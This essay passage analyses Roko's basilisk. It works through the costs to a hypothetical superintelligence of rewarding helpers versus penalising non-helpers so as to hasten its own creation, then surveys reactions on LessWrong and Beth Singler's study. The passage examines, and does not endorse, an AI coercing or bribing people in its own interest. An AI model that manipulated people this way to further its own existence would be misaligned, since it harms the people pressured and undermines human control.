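People have no general reason to refuse offers. If the woman would gain more from a reward than she gives up, and can rely on getting it, she is better off accepting, and so is the AI. An offer that most people ignore would not burden the AI, because it would have fewer people to reward, whereas penalties become harder to carry out as more people ignore them.

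The table assumes, as before, that 100 people foresee the AI and each helper brings it forward by 0.04 days. For comparison, it also assumes that rewards and penalties are equally persuasive.

| People who help | Gain to the AI | Cost of rewarding them | Cost of penalising the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 9 | 180 | 18 | 182 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 198 |
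| 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Rewards are worthwhile for the AI here even if only one person responds, because each helper brings in 20 units and the AI spends 2 on rewarding her. When the AI threatens penalties instead, each refusal helps protect everyone else.

Even with this advantage, rewards are credible only if the AI chooses by policy and values having arrived sooner, and if the woman's expectation of a reward depends on what the AI will really do.

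Some helpers would have given the money without the offer. In the table, the AI rewards only people whom the offer persuaded. Suppose one person helped because of the offer and 20 others helped because they cared about the future. If the AI could not tell them apart and rewarded all 21, it would spend 42 units to gain 20.

A further problem is how large the reward should be. An AI might gain enormously from the woman's $1,000 and repay her $1,001. She would make a $1 profit but receive almost none of the benefit. This is the ultimatum game again, except that the woman cannot reject a low offer, because she gave the money before the AI could set its terms.

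### How people have responded

Most of what we know about how people react to the argument comes from LessWrong, the website where it began. A user called Gwern reported there that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". Gwern also found it funny that outsiders were so confident about who was affected when they didn't know any such people.

In a 2023 post meant to reassure anxious readers, Raemon wrote that about once a month the site's moderators heard from a new user worried about Roko's argument or something similar. Explanations seldom satisfied these users, who usually replied with a special case the explanation had not covered. Raemon thought many were caught in a loop of anxiety that further study made worse, and mostly recommended things like sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the worry lasted, a therapist. Raemon also knew around 100 people who took acausal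 trade seriously but did not worry about acausal threats.

These are the impressions of two people who know the site well. The moderators hear only from people who write to them, so Raemon's count leaves out readers who privately worried about the idea or dismissed it. Raemon's 100 acquaintances are not a random sample either.

*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, examines what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments and how the forum reacted to it. She treats the expectation of a superintelligent being with its own aims as an example of implicit religion, meaning an outlook that resembles religion in a setting considered secular. She finds this notable in a community that prized rationality and looked down on religion. Her comparison helps explain why the idea still affects some people who don't find the reasoning convincing, but it doesn't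 measure how many of them changed jobs or gave away money because of it.

The argument depends on that kind of change, because fear brings a superintelligence closer only if it leads someone to do or fund useful work. Being polite to a chatbot in case a later AI remembers does not speed up that AI's arrival. Fear can also work against the AI, as it did when it led Roko to conclude that nobody should build one like it.

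Donations of the woman's size would have very little effect. At the earlier estimate of three seconds for each $1,000, 100 donors like her would bring the AI forward by five minutes. With tracking at 0.5 and a day worth 1,000 units, the AI would gain less than 2 units, and rewarding them all would take 200. A day would have to be worth more than about 115,000 units to justify the rewards. The figure of 0.04 days for each helper assumes a far larger effect. It is almost an hour, which is worth about $1.1 million to a project that spends $10 billion a year.

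A gifted researcher or a billionaire could easily contribute that much. A few such people might be acting on a hope of reward or a fear of penalty without telling anyone, and forum posts or a study of the forum would probably not reveal it. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to build more capable AI, and salaries, shares and scientific curiosity motivate their staff. Finding out whether the argument had made any difference would require separating its influence from all of these, and the reports from LessWrong do not do that.
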